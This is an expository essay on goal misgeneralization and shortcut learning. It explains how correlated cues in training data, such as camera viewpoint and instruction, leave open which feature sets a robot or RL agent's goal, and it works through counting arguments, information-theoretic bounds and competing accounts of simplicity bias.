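# How correlated training contexts leave open which cue sets an AI system's goal

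## What it means for training to leave the goal rule open

Engineers train many AI systems to pursue different goals on different occasions, and they use a signal in the input to specify the goal. A robot gets a written instruction, a game-playing agent gets a picture of the object to reach, and a language model gets a prompt. In the training data, other features of the input (the background, the camera angle, the wording) often correlate with that signal. A system can then choose its goal based on the background and get the same training scores as if it had used the instruction. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and language modelling have all encountered this ambiguity, mostly under different names.

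Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements), on two batches of demonstrations. One batch always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave the policy instruction D from viewpoint A, the arm carried out C. The demonstrations had never contradicted the rule "from viewpoint A, do C".

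The same thing happens with far more data. Xing and colleagues also tested three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot episodes. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task in the collection, all three policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, every vision-language-action model tested kept a high success rate when the language input was removed. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the instruction affects what the model does.

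### Policies, goals and contexts

A policy maps the state of the world to actions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write as E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

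Imitation learning uses no reward. The system gets recordings of someone doing the task, and training makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training maximizes E[log π(a|s)] over the recorded pairs of state s and action a (*Relay Policy Learning*, 2019). The robot with the two viewpoints learned by imitation.

To train one policy to serve several goals, designers give it the goal as an extra input and write the policy as π(a|s,g). The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines a goal as a vector g that goes into the policy, a reward function that scores states for that goal, and a function that sets the timescale for achieving it. The vector and the reward function are separate, and the designer pairs them. The policy receives only the vector. The reward function (or, in imitation learning, the demonstrator's purpose)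 affects it only through the training signal. It is an open question whether the trained policy will pair vectors with goals as the designer did.

The contextual Markov decision process represents everything else in the input as a context. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a task, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) added a function c ↦ M(c) that assigns each context c its own decision process. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently by age and device, and they mostly studied contexts that the learner cannot see. For visible contexts, they remark that the problem reduces to generalizing correctly from the context, and that with K contexts one can learn K separate models. This works for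 those K contexts, but the separate models don't determine what to do in a new one, which is where the robot went wrong.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out that some parts of a context change how the world responds to actions, while others specify the task by changing the reward. The designer knows which parts are which, but a robot policy receives an image and a sentence with no labels identifying their roles.

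The *context* is everything the system is given in an episode, including whatever should determine the goal. The *binding* is the rule that maps features of the context to the goal a trained system pursues. The *intended cue* is the feature that the designers mean to set the goal (the instruction, for the robot), and an *incidental cue* is any other feature that correlates with the goal in training (the viewpoint). A *conflict case* is a context in which the intended and incidental cues indicate different goals, such as instruction D from viewpoint A. A *shortcut* is a binding that relies on an incidental cue and fits the training data.

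"Pursues" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and their definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally. "Intended" refers to what the designers wanted, which the data do not contain. The incidental cue may be something an engineer would not think to list. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. trained agents in a simple environment where the explicit input specified only some of the goals, and the agents generally pursued a mixture. The choice among goals was often inexplicable, and Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determined it.

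### Two cues, four rules

The smallest version of the problem has two cues with two values each. In the robot example, instruction and viewpoint make four combinations, and training covers two of them.

| Instruction | Viewpoint | In training? | Follow the instruction | Follow the viewpoint | AND: do D only if both cues point to D | OR: do D if either cue points to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
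| C | A | yes | C | C | C | C |
| D | B | yes | D | D | D | D |
| D | A | no | D | C | C | D |
| C | B | no | C | D | C | D |

A rule assigns C or D to each of four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The demonstrations fix the answer in two rows, leaving 2² = 4 rules that fit the training data perfectly.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not favor any of the four rules over the others. Each new one falls in the first or second row, where the rules agree, so the enlarged dataset is equally probable under all four. In Bayesian terms, the odds between any two of the rules are the same after training as before, whether there are ten demonstrations or ten million. The system still has to do something in the third row, but if it comes out of training with one particular rule, the data don't explain why it has that rule rather than one of the other three. *Distinguishing rule-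 and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) makes the general point that data always underdetermine how a learner extrapolates, and that the rest is determined by its inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others. Shah and colleagues add that chance also plays a part, for instance through the random starting values of the network's parameters.

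The table also shows that a single failure doesn't identify the rule the policy follows. When told D from viewpoint A, the arm carried out C. This rules out "follow the instruction" and OR, but fits "follow the viewpoint" and AND equally well. Under AND, the policy might have been doing C by default and D only when both cues indicated D. The reverse pairing, instruction C from viewpoint B, distinguishes the two remaining rules.

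Experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues give some reason to take rules that use both cues seriously, including AND, though it may look contrived. They trained learners on examples in which two features always agreed, such as the colour and shape of an object with a made-up name, and then tested them on a combination they had held back. In another condition, the learner also saw a third combination, in which one feature took a new value while the name stayed the same. This is direct evidence that the feature does not determine the name, so a learner looking for a minimal rule would drop it. Standard neural networks only partly dropped it. They tended to judge a new case by its resemblance to the training examples across all the features at once.

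In the robot's case, adding demonstrations of instruction D from viewpoint A would eliminate two of the four rules, leaving the intended rule and OR. Eliminating OR would require demonstrations of the fourth row as well.

The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of cues. Three cues allow eight combinations, but if the cues always agree in training, only two of those combinations appear, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. With four cues, 16,384 rules fit. Most of these rules are strange and no network is likely to learn them, so the raw count is a poor measure of the danger. The count still shows why *task variation* includes both how many different goals designers train and how freely they combine those goals with other features of the context. If designers film ten instructions from ten cameras, with one camera for each instruction, instruction and viewpoint remain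 as correlated as they were with two instructions and two cameras.

### Which cue, and which goal

Even if the binding is as intended and the robot does go by the instruction, training may also have left open what the instruction has come to stand for.

A maze experiment shows this second gap by itself. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent went past it to the corner. In every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" had required the same moves. The agent had one goal throughout and received no instruction, so it didn't have to work out which cue should select the goal.

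*Goal aliasing* is a descriptive name for cases where two different goals call for the same behaviour in every training context, so training cannot distinguish between them. (In signal processing, aliasing happens when two different waves yield the same samples.) *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a slightly weaker condition. A training level is "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the stand-in. The condition is weaker than full aliasing because a policy that is optimal for the true goal can still do poorly on the stand-in.

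One can also start from the trained system and collect every goal that fits its behavior in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the system took the best available action in every state it visited during training. For an agent trained on a video game where the coin is always at the end of the level, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

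Aliasing can also occur without a fixed position. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trains agents to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. That training does not determine which object the agent should choose when it is later offered a red ring and a blue cross.

The two gaps need separate tests, even though both look from the outside like a system pursuing the wrong thing. A maze agent might be trained with two instructions, "cheese" and "water". During training, the walls are blue whenever the instruction is "cheese" and red whenever it is "water", and the cheese is always at the top right and the water at the bottom left. Repainting the walls tests the binding, meaning whether the agent follows the word or the wall color. If it follows the word, then when told "cheese" in a red maze it goes to the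 top right, finds the cheese still there, and passes. It may still have learned that "cheese" means the top right corner. Only moving the cheese would reveal this, so an engineer who tested only the binding would approve the agent.

Real robots may well have both problems at once. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates two routes by which an instruction can steer a vision-language-action model. In the first, the model locates the named object in the image and moves toward it. In the second, the instruction shapes the movement directly and can override what the image shows. A robot using the direct route follows instructions in the sense that a different sentence sends the arm somewhere else. But it may have learned to link the sentence to a familiar movement that happens to end at the object, rather than to the object itself.

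### Competent, and wrong

Learning a shortcut differs from overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training sample, so fresh data from the same source expose the error, and training on enough of them fixes it. A shortcut still works on fresh data from the same source, because the viewpoint still goes with the instruction and the cheese is still in the corner. The standard safeguard of holding back part of the data for validation therefore doesn't detect it.

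It also differs from a loss of ability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It would have scored better by doing nothing or moving at random.

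It is not always clear whether a system is pursuing a different goal or lacks the ability to do the task. π0 had never seen a demonstration of D from viewpoint A, so it may have been unable to do D from there. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose calling a system capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task. By that standard, π0 was probably capable, because after Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, it succeeded in most trials of the pairings it had never seen. An arm that merely lacked the skill for D would also be more likely to fumble than to carry out C.

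Goal misgeneralization is the established name for competently pursuing the wrong goal after correct training feedback. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. They took the term from Shah and colleagues, having used "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. Shah and colleagues extended the definition to other kinds of learning. Most examples in both papers have a single intended goal throughout, so they bear more directly on aliasing than on the binding.

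Someone who has to vouch for a system trained on several goals therefore has four questions to answer, in order. The first is which rules the training data leave open. This is a property of the data, so it can be studied before any model exists. The second is which of those rules the system will learn. That depends on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on solutions that are simpler by a stated measure before others that also fit the data, and on *salience*, how readily a given network and training method learn to use a feature. The third is how to test which rule a finished system has learned, since ordinary validation cannot show it. The fourth is what change to the data or the training will correct the rule if it is the wrong one.

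## Measuring how much the training data leave open

To measure what the data leave open, an engineer first lists the intended cue and every possible incidental one, such as the camera, background, lighting, table, wording or demonstrator. The engineer then tabulates which combinations of cue values occur in the training episodes, how often, and with which goal. Finally, the engineer works out how much freedom is left by the combinations that never occur, either by counting the rules that fit the data or by measuring information in bits.

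The table should include tasks that nobody recorded. *When Vision Overrides Language* describes a set of feasible tasks for any fixed camera image, and a robot dataset often contains only one of them. If the table has no columns for the others, the scene will look unambiguous even though other tasks were possible.

### Counting the rules that fit

If k binary cues always agree in training, 2^k − 2 combinations of cues never occur, and 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the training data. This gives 4 rules for two cues, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. Each new combination that the engineer records halves the number of rules that fit, so with four cues it takes 14 new combinations to get down to one rule.

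With more than two goals, the number of rules that fit the training data can become enormous. If there are ten goals and ten instructions, each filmed from one of ten cameras, the data fill 10 of 100 cells and 10^90 rules fit. Filming every instruction from one extra camera reduces that to 10^80. The extra filming may still be useful, because the count doesn't measure how probable each rule is.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) show that the number of functions that fit the training data can be a poor guide to how a network generalises. They trained networks on functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 of these leaves 2^64 functions that fit, about 2 × 10^19. A learner that picks uniformly among those functions does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, because half of the functions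 get any given unseen input right and half get it wrong. The trained networks did much better than chance on simple target functions, because they strongly favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even in a network they had set up to have a weaker preference, random parameters produce the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function.

So although 16,384 rules fit the data, the intended rule's chance could be far better than 1 in 16,384, or far worse if some incidental cue offers a simpler rule. Under a uniform choice among the fitting rules, filling one cell would never improve the odds on any other cell, but π0 got better at pairings it had never seen once it had demonstrations of a third object.

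The count still shows whether more than one rule fits and which cells are responsible. Its other weakness is that it treats a combination as settled even if it occurs only once in a million episodes. Distinguishing rare combinations from common ones requires their frequencies.

### How much ignoring the instruction can cost

Let v denote the scene, l the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(l|v) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the instruction once the scene is known. It is 0 if the scene determines the instruction, and 1 if two instructions remain equally likely. The conditional mutual information I(a;l|v) is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action when the scene is already known.

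The joint uncertainty about action and instruction, given the scene, splits in two ways:

H(a,l|v) = H(a|v) + H(l|a,v) = H(l|v) + H(a|l,v)

Rearranging gives two expressions for the conditional mutual information:

I(a;l|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|l,v) = H(l|v) − H(l|a,v)

Instructions come from a discrete list, so H(l|a,v) can't be negative, and therefore I(a;l|v) is at most H(l|v).

The first of the two expressions links I(a;l|v) to training loss. Behaviour cloning minimizes the average of −log π(a|v,l), whose lowest possible value is H(a|l,v). For a policy that ignores the instruction, the lowest possible value is H(a|v). The difference is exactly I(a;l|v), which is at most H(l|v), so ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most H(l|v). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives the bound this way for vision-language-action models.

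Suppose there are two tasks and the scene predicts the instruction 95% of the time. Then H(l|v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits. If the two tasks need clearly different movements, the action determines the instruction, so H(l|a,v) is zero and a policy that ignores the instruction incurs the full 0.29 bits of extra loss.

| How often the scene predicts the instruction | Most that ignoring the instruction can cost (bits) | Conflict cases in 10,000 episodes |
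|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 |

In practice, the pressure to use the instruction is weaker than it looks from these figures. A robot demonstration has many frames, and once the arm has started toward an object, the image shows which task is under way. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore has extra loss mostly at the start. If all 0.29 bits of extra loss occur there, the average over 200 frames is about 0.001 bits per frame.

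### Getting the number from a real dataset

When there are only a few types of starting scene, the entropy of the task given the scene can be calculated from a table of task counts. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) groups a dataset's tasks by starting scene. If every task has equally many demonstrations, the entropy is the average of log₂(number of tasks sharing the scene), weighted by each scene's share of the tasks. The paper's own benchmark has 75 tasks in six starting scenes (four scenes with sixteen tasks, one with seven, one with four), which gives an entropy of 3.782 bits. The paper reports 0.880 bits for the four LIBERO suites.

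Most of the 0.880-bit average comes from one of LIBERO's four suites. The Goal suite puts ten tasks in one scene, which leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of ambiguity, and a quarter of that, 0.83 bits, goes into the average. The other three suites have almost no ambiguity, so researchers should calculate the figure separately for each suite.

Real camera images are too varied to sort into a few types, so the alternative is to train a classifier to predict the instruction from the image and use its average log loss on held-out episodes as the estimate of H(l|v). In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the related question of how much a robot arm's movement reveals about the instruction's verb beyond what the first and last frames reveal. With 27,271 episodes of real-robot data, they trained classifiers to guess which of 17 verbs the instruction contained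 and measured the loss on held-out episodes. They estimated that the movement added 0.059 bits.

On average, a classifier's held-out loss can't go below the true entropy, so a weak classifier overstates the uncertainty and makes a dataset look safer than it is. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that a shortcut is available, but a high one may only mean that the classifier missed cues a better network would use to predict the instruction.

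Xu and colleagues also used a classifier. They report an H(l|v) of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO, which has ten instructions, and 0.072 for their own pick-and-place dataset, which has 75. They conclude from the second figure that policies trained on their dataset need the instruction. But a choice among 75 equally likely instructions is worth 6.2 bits, and 0.072 is only one or two percent of that (they don't give the unit). The figure also looks too low, because each scene contains four objects and the one to pick up is selected at random, so the starting image should leave about two bits open. They probably sampled frames at random from whole trajectories, and many of those frames show the gripper already at the target. They also mention no held-out episodes, and a classifier that has memorized its training episodes will give a low figure for any dataset. Finding out whether the instruction has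 to set the goal requires testing the classifier on the first frames of episodes it wasn't trained on.

### What the bound doesn't rule out

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same inequality. When the scene determines the instruction, the mutual information is zero, "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between action and instruction beyond what the scene captures.

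The bound limits how much the instruction can add for a policy that already uses the scene. It doesn't imply that the policy can't come to rely on the instruction, because a policy can use the instruction *instead of* the incidental cue. In the two-viewpoint robot data, the viewpoint and the instruction can each be inferred from the other. Swapping them in the derivation would therefore imply that the policy can't learn to go by the viewpoint, which is what it mostly did. Both rules reach the same minimal loss, and the argument applies equally to both, so it can't rule out either one.

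Lian and colleagues also make the point with Bayes' rule, π(a|v,l) = p(l|a,v) p(a|v) / p(l|v), which reduces to p(a|v) when the scene determines the instruction. This is correct for the pairs that occur in the data. In a conflict case, p(l|v) is zero and the formula becomes 0/0, so it does not constrain what the policy does there.

The instruction also influences training from the start. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues analyze a linear model whose weights all start at zero. The first gradient on each cue's weight is proportional to how strongly that cue covaries with the correct output. Both cues covary with it, so the first training step changes both weights. Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on perfectly paired data, and it still carried out the instructed task in about a fifth of the conflict trials, though this may be due to its pretraining.

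Xu and colleagues first claim that training "admits" a shortcut. They then add that a vision-only policy is simpler, and conclude that the final model will be vision-only. This conclusion assumes that training favors the simpler of the rules that fit the data, which needs separate evidence. *APT* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, makes only the weaker claim that the objective admits a shortcut, and the inequality supports that claim. Even the weaker claim describes a serious problem, because when H(l|v) is zero, nothing in the training loss pushes a policy off the shortcut once the policy has adopted it.

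### Datasets assembled from separate subsets

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, and pooling them can itself create the correlation. Of the 182,158 tasks that Xing and colleagues counted in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. They model such a dataset as two subsets of equal size. Within each subset, the task-relevant factor (such as the instruction l) and the irrelevant one (such as the viewpoint v) are independent. They measure the correlation in the pooled data with normalized mutual information, 2I(l;v) / (H(l) + H(v)), which ranges from 0 for unrelated factors to 1 for factors that determine each other.

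Their first proposition is that if the subsets share no instructions or viewpoints, the normalized mutual information is 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of four entropies, those of the instruction and the viewpoint in each subset. The viewpoint identifies the subset an episode comes from, which gives one bit of information about the instruction because the subsets are equally large. It gives no further information because the factors are independent within each subset, so I(l;v) = 1. The pooled entropy of each factor is the average of its two subset entropies plus one bit for the choice of subset, so H(l) + H(v) = C/2 + 2. Dividing 2I(l;v) = 2 by this sum gives 4/(C + 4).

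If each subset has only one instruction and one viewpoint, C = 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C = 8, and the measure falls to 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within subsets weakens the spurious correlation.

The raw mutual information between viewpoint and instruction is 1 bit in both cases, and the normalized measure falls only because its denominator grows. The viewpoint still determines which half of the instructions can appear. But the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the viewpoint is known, H(l|v), rises from 0 to 2 bits (three bits for eight instructions, minus the one bit that the viewpoint provides). A policy that ignores the instruction therefore now fits the training data poorly. However, a policy can still fit the data perfectly by identifying the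 laboratory from the camera image and using the instruction only to choose among that laboratory's four tasks. If such a policy sees the first laboratory but receives an instruction from the second, it may well carry out one of the first laboratory's tasks. With m equally large subsets that share nothing, the raw mutual information is log₂ m bits, so pooling more such laboratories makes the viewpoint more informative about the instruction.

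The assumption of independence within subsets doesn't always hold either. In Berkeley AutoLab's UR5 recordings, one of the pooled datasets, Xing and colleagues found that the background changed with human activity at the same times as the tasks did.

Their second proposition, about overlapping subsets, is wrong as stated. It says the normalized mutual information is at most 1 − C/(C + 4 − O), where O is the sum of the probabilities that each subset gives to the shared instructions and shared viewpoints. Suppose the first subset uses one instruction 95% of the time and, independently, one viewpoint 95% of the time, while the second subset has the opposite preferences. Every value occurs in both subsets, so O = 4 and the bound is zero. But in the pooled data each viewpoint goes with its usual instruction 90.5% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.55 bits, or 0.55 after normalizing.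 The proof wrongly assumes that factors that are independent within each subset are also independent in the mixture.

Xing and colleagues conclude from the bound that subsets should overlap, which is still sound advice if the subsets use the shared values in similar proportions. Someone with a real dataset can instead calculate the mutual information directly from the pooled table.

### The same problem in meta-learning

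Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. The examples correspond to the instruction, since they specify the task, and the new input corresponds to the scene. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call tasks *mutually exclusive* when no single function can solve all of them without each task's examples. Designers of image-classification benchmarks make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels. The same kind of picture is class 3 in one task and class 1 in the next, so a model has to use the examples.

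Shuffling isn't always possible. In one of their test problems, a model sees a picture of an object and has to give its rotation relative to a standard pose. The standard pose differs from object to object, and the examples show what it is. With only 50 training objects, a network can recognize each one, memorize its standard pose, and ignore the examples, so it has no way to handle a new object.

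Yin and colleagues define *complete memorization* as I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0, where D is the task data, x* the new input, θ the trained parameters and ŷ* the model's prediction. This means that once the input and the parameters are given, the prediction doesn't depend on the task data. I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) describes a trained model, while I(y*; D | x*), with the true answer y*, describes the tasks. Memorization does harm when I(y*; D | x*) is much larger than I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ), because the model then ignores data that it needs. The argument that a vanishing I(a;l|v) prevents learning confuses the two quantities by inferring a zero in the model from a zero in the data.

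Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that memorization is common all the same. Two standard methods learned to fit sine waves of varying amplitude from a few points, but when an added input identified the amplitude, both ended up ignoring the points. On a character-recognition benchmark with fixed labels and 20 classes, one of the methods scored 7.8% on new characters, compared with 5% for guessing. On the pose problem, Yin and colleagues found some solutions to the training objective that memorized and others that used the task data. The training data therefore allowed both, but the memorizing solutions had lower training error.

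Several remedies followed. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) describes meta-augmentation, which adds randomness to the data to discourage trivial solutions, and meta-dropout, which perturbs the inputs with learned noise. It also proposes a penalty that pushes a model's representations of different tasks apart. The robotics papers of 2025 and 2026 treat much the same problem, with the instruction in place of the task data. A single scene recorded with two instructions that need different actions is enough to make tasks mutually exclusive, but the measure in these papers, H(l|v), is graded because it also depends on how often that happens.

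### Three regimes

When the cues always agree, the conditional entropy H(l|v) is zero, and more data of the same kind can't determine which cue sets the goal. The engineer has to record new combinations of cues or find out which rule training tends to produce.

When the cues nearly always agree, training can distinguish between them only through the rare cases where they conflict. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, any share of conflict cases above zero would be enough, provided that they cover every missing combination. Real training has limited data and imperfect optimization, so a small share may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a corresponding result for stand-in goals. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the stand-in can lose a substantial amount of true reward, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some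 policy comes within ε of the best training score and still pursues the stand-in goal in deployment. This policy behaves correctly on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each level in the share α, so its average loss is at most α. The theorem does not show how likely training is to find such a policy.

Labelling errors matter a great deal when conflict cases are rare. If the scene predicts the instruction in 99% of 10,000 episodes, the other 100 are conflict cases. Annotators who attach the wrong instruction to 1% of episodes create about 100 more that look like conflict cases in which the demonstrator followed the scene. These false cases roughly cancel out the evidence from the real ones.

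The conflict cases can also all be of one type. Suppose scene A comes with instruction D 10% of the time and with C otherwise, while scene B always comes with D. Because C never appears in scene B, the rule "do D if either cue points to D" still fits the data. The missing combination is visible in the table but not in the entropy. If the scenes are equally common, H(l|v) is 0.23 bits, which looks like reasonable pressure to use the instruction.

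When the cues are independent, H(l|v) equals H(l), and the penalty for ignoring the instruction is as large as it can be. But the instruction must be independent of the whole scene, not just of each visual cue separately. Suppose the instruction is C whenever viewpoint and table colour match under some pairing, and D whenever they don't. Then the instruction is independent of viewpoint and of table colour, but the two together determine it. Only four of the eight combinations of instruction, viewpoint and table colour occur, and 16 rules fit.

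A dataset that passes this check ensures only that the policy must use the instruction. Policies do use it in RoboFollow, where most scenes have sixteen tasks. On the tasks about spatial relations, the model π0.5 chose correctly 99% of the time with the instruction and 16% with an empty one. When Guo and colleagues kept the instructions but swapped the positions of the objects, π0.5's accuracy fell to 46%, and π0's fell from 98% to zero. They suggest that the policies treat an instruction as a label for a task and don't connect its words to the objects. To detect this in the data, the engineer would have to add object position to the list of cues.

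## Why training prefers some rules: the competing accounts of simplicity

Simplicity bias is the usual explanation for why training produces one rule that fits the data rather than another. To use this bias to predict a robot's goal rule, an engineer has to know what counts as simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions from the research literature and finds no consensus. Paren expects the definitions to agree about most functions outside specially constructed examples, but they can disagree about which of two cues will set a goal.

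### Four measures that can disagree

Arguments about shortcuts mostly rely on four measures of a rule's simplicity. The first is description length, the number of bits needed to write the rule down. The second is the number of inputs the rule uses, and the third is the sum of the squares of the network's weights. The fourth is how early the rule appears during gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss.

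In the robot data with two viewpoints, the two obvious rules, "follow the viewpoint" and "follow the instruction", are equally simple by description length and by number of cues. Each uses one cue and a table with two entries.

If simplicity means small weights, the simplest rule combines both cues. Suppose each cue has the value +1 when it points to D and −1 when it points to C, and the policy computes w₁ × instruction + w₂ × viewpoint, which should be +1 for D and −1 for C. Using one cue takes weights of 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1, while using both equally takes weights of ½ and ½, whose squares add up to ½. The combined rule therefore has the smallest weights even though it uses more inputs than necessary, and when the cues conflict it outputs 0, which indicates neither D nor C.

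The scale of the cues also affects which one the policy follows. If the viewpoint shifts the input by ±3 and the instruction by ±1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.1 for the instruction and 0.3 for the viewpoint. Gradient descent on squared error finds these weights if it starts from zero. Given instruction D from viewpoint A, the policy outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and does C. It now follows the viewpoint, even though the two rules are still equally short.

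A rule with a short description isn't always learned early, either. Paren trained networks on parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. With 12 input bits and a subset of six, there are 924 possible subsets, so specifying the right one takes only ten bits. Yet a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) failed to learn such problems in 10,000 training steps when every batch consisted of new examples. No group of bits predicts the answer unless it includes the whole subset, so gradient descent gets little guidance until it has found almost all of it.

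Learning to follow an instruction can pose a milder form of the same difficulty. If the objects change places between episodes, the word "cup" and the layout of the table predict which way the arm should move only in combination. Transformers typically learn such interactions later than simpler ones, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). If each scene always comes with the same task, the image alone predicts the movement, which gives the shortcut of ignoring the instruction an early advantage.

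### Is it simpler to ignore the instruction?

Xu and colleagues call the vision-only policy simpler because it drops an input, which barely raises the training loss. *APT* adds that gradient descent is biased toward this policy when the action expert, the part of the network that generates movements, starts from random weights.

Counting inputs gives some support to this argument. A robot needs the camera image to steer its arm whatever rule it follows, so choosing the task from the image adds no input, whereas choosing it from the instruction adds one. But the count leaves out what the network has to store to choose the task without the instruction.

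Yin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for meta-learning. They expect a network that memorizes its training tasks to be more complex than one that infers each task from the examples specifying it, because a network that ignores those examples has to store everything it needs about every training task in its weights.

The two papers measure different things, so each can be right about its own measure. Their claims about which solution needs more storage conflict only if both apply to the same number of tasks.

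### A lookup table against a general rule

Suppose a dataset has N distinguishable scenes, each paired with one of K behaviours in no pattern. A policy that ignores the instruction needs a lookup table from scenes to behaviours. Each entry takes log₂ K bits, so the table takes about N log₂ K bits. A general rule for following instructions (interpret the sentence, find the object it names, choose the movement) takes a fixed number of bits, R, however many scenes there are.

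With 16 behaviours, each entry takes 4 bits. If R is 10,000, the table takes fewer bits than the general rule below 2,500 scenes and more above that. The value of R is invented, and the next table shows how strongly the crossover point depends on it.

| Cost of the general rule | Break-even with 2 behaviours | Break-even with 16 behaviours | Break-even with 256 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 scenes | 250 scenes | 125 scenes |
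| 10,000 bits | 10,000 scenes | 2,500 scenes | 1,250 scenes |
| 100,000 bits | 100,000 scenes | 25,000 scenes | 12,500 scenes |

The calculation leaves out the skills that both policies need, such as recognizing scenes and moving the arm. By this account, Xu and colleagues are right about small or repetitive datasets, and Yin and colleagues about large and varied ones. It may also explain why memorization was so common in Yin and colleagues' pose problem, which had only 50 training objects. Storing each object's standard pose to the nearest 10 degrees takes about 5.2 bits, or 260 bits for all 50. A general method for working out the pose from examples could easily require more.

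This matters for task variation because N counts different scenes, not episodes. Recording a thousand more demonstrations in an old scene doesn't make the lookup table any longer. New scenes also add little if they follow a pattern. If 50 laboratories each record one of 16 tasks, the shortcut needs only 50 entries, or 200 bits, even if each laboratory rearranges its workspace every day. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and one policy's success rate on new pairings dropped to zero. A lookup table from ten viewpoints to ten tasks takes only about 33 bits.

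If each scene is recorded with several tasks, a policy can't succeed with a table that uses the scene alone, but it can still memorize pairs of scene and instruction. For RoboFollow's 75 tasks, 75 entries of 6.2 bits take about 470 bits. That is still very little, which fits with π0's collapse on spatial tasks when the experimenters swapped the objects' positions. Memorizing takes many bits only if the correct movement varies with both the instruction and the layout.

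### When the shortcut is cheap but imperfect

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop this kind of accounting into a theory of which cue a network uses. They give each candidate rule a total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

Here N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the answers than the best possible predictor. According to the theory, the network will use the rule with the lowest total. When N is small, that rule relies on a cue that takes few bits to describe but is unreliable. As N grows, a more reliable cue that takes more bits to describe gives the lowest total.

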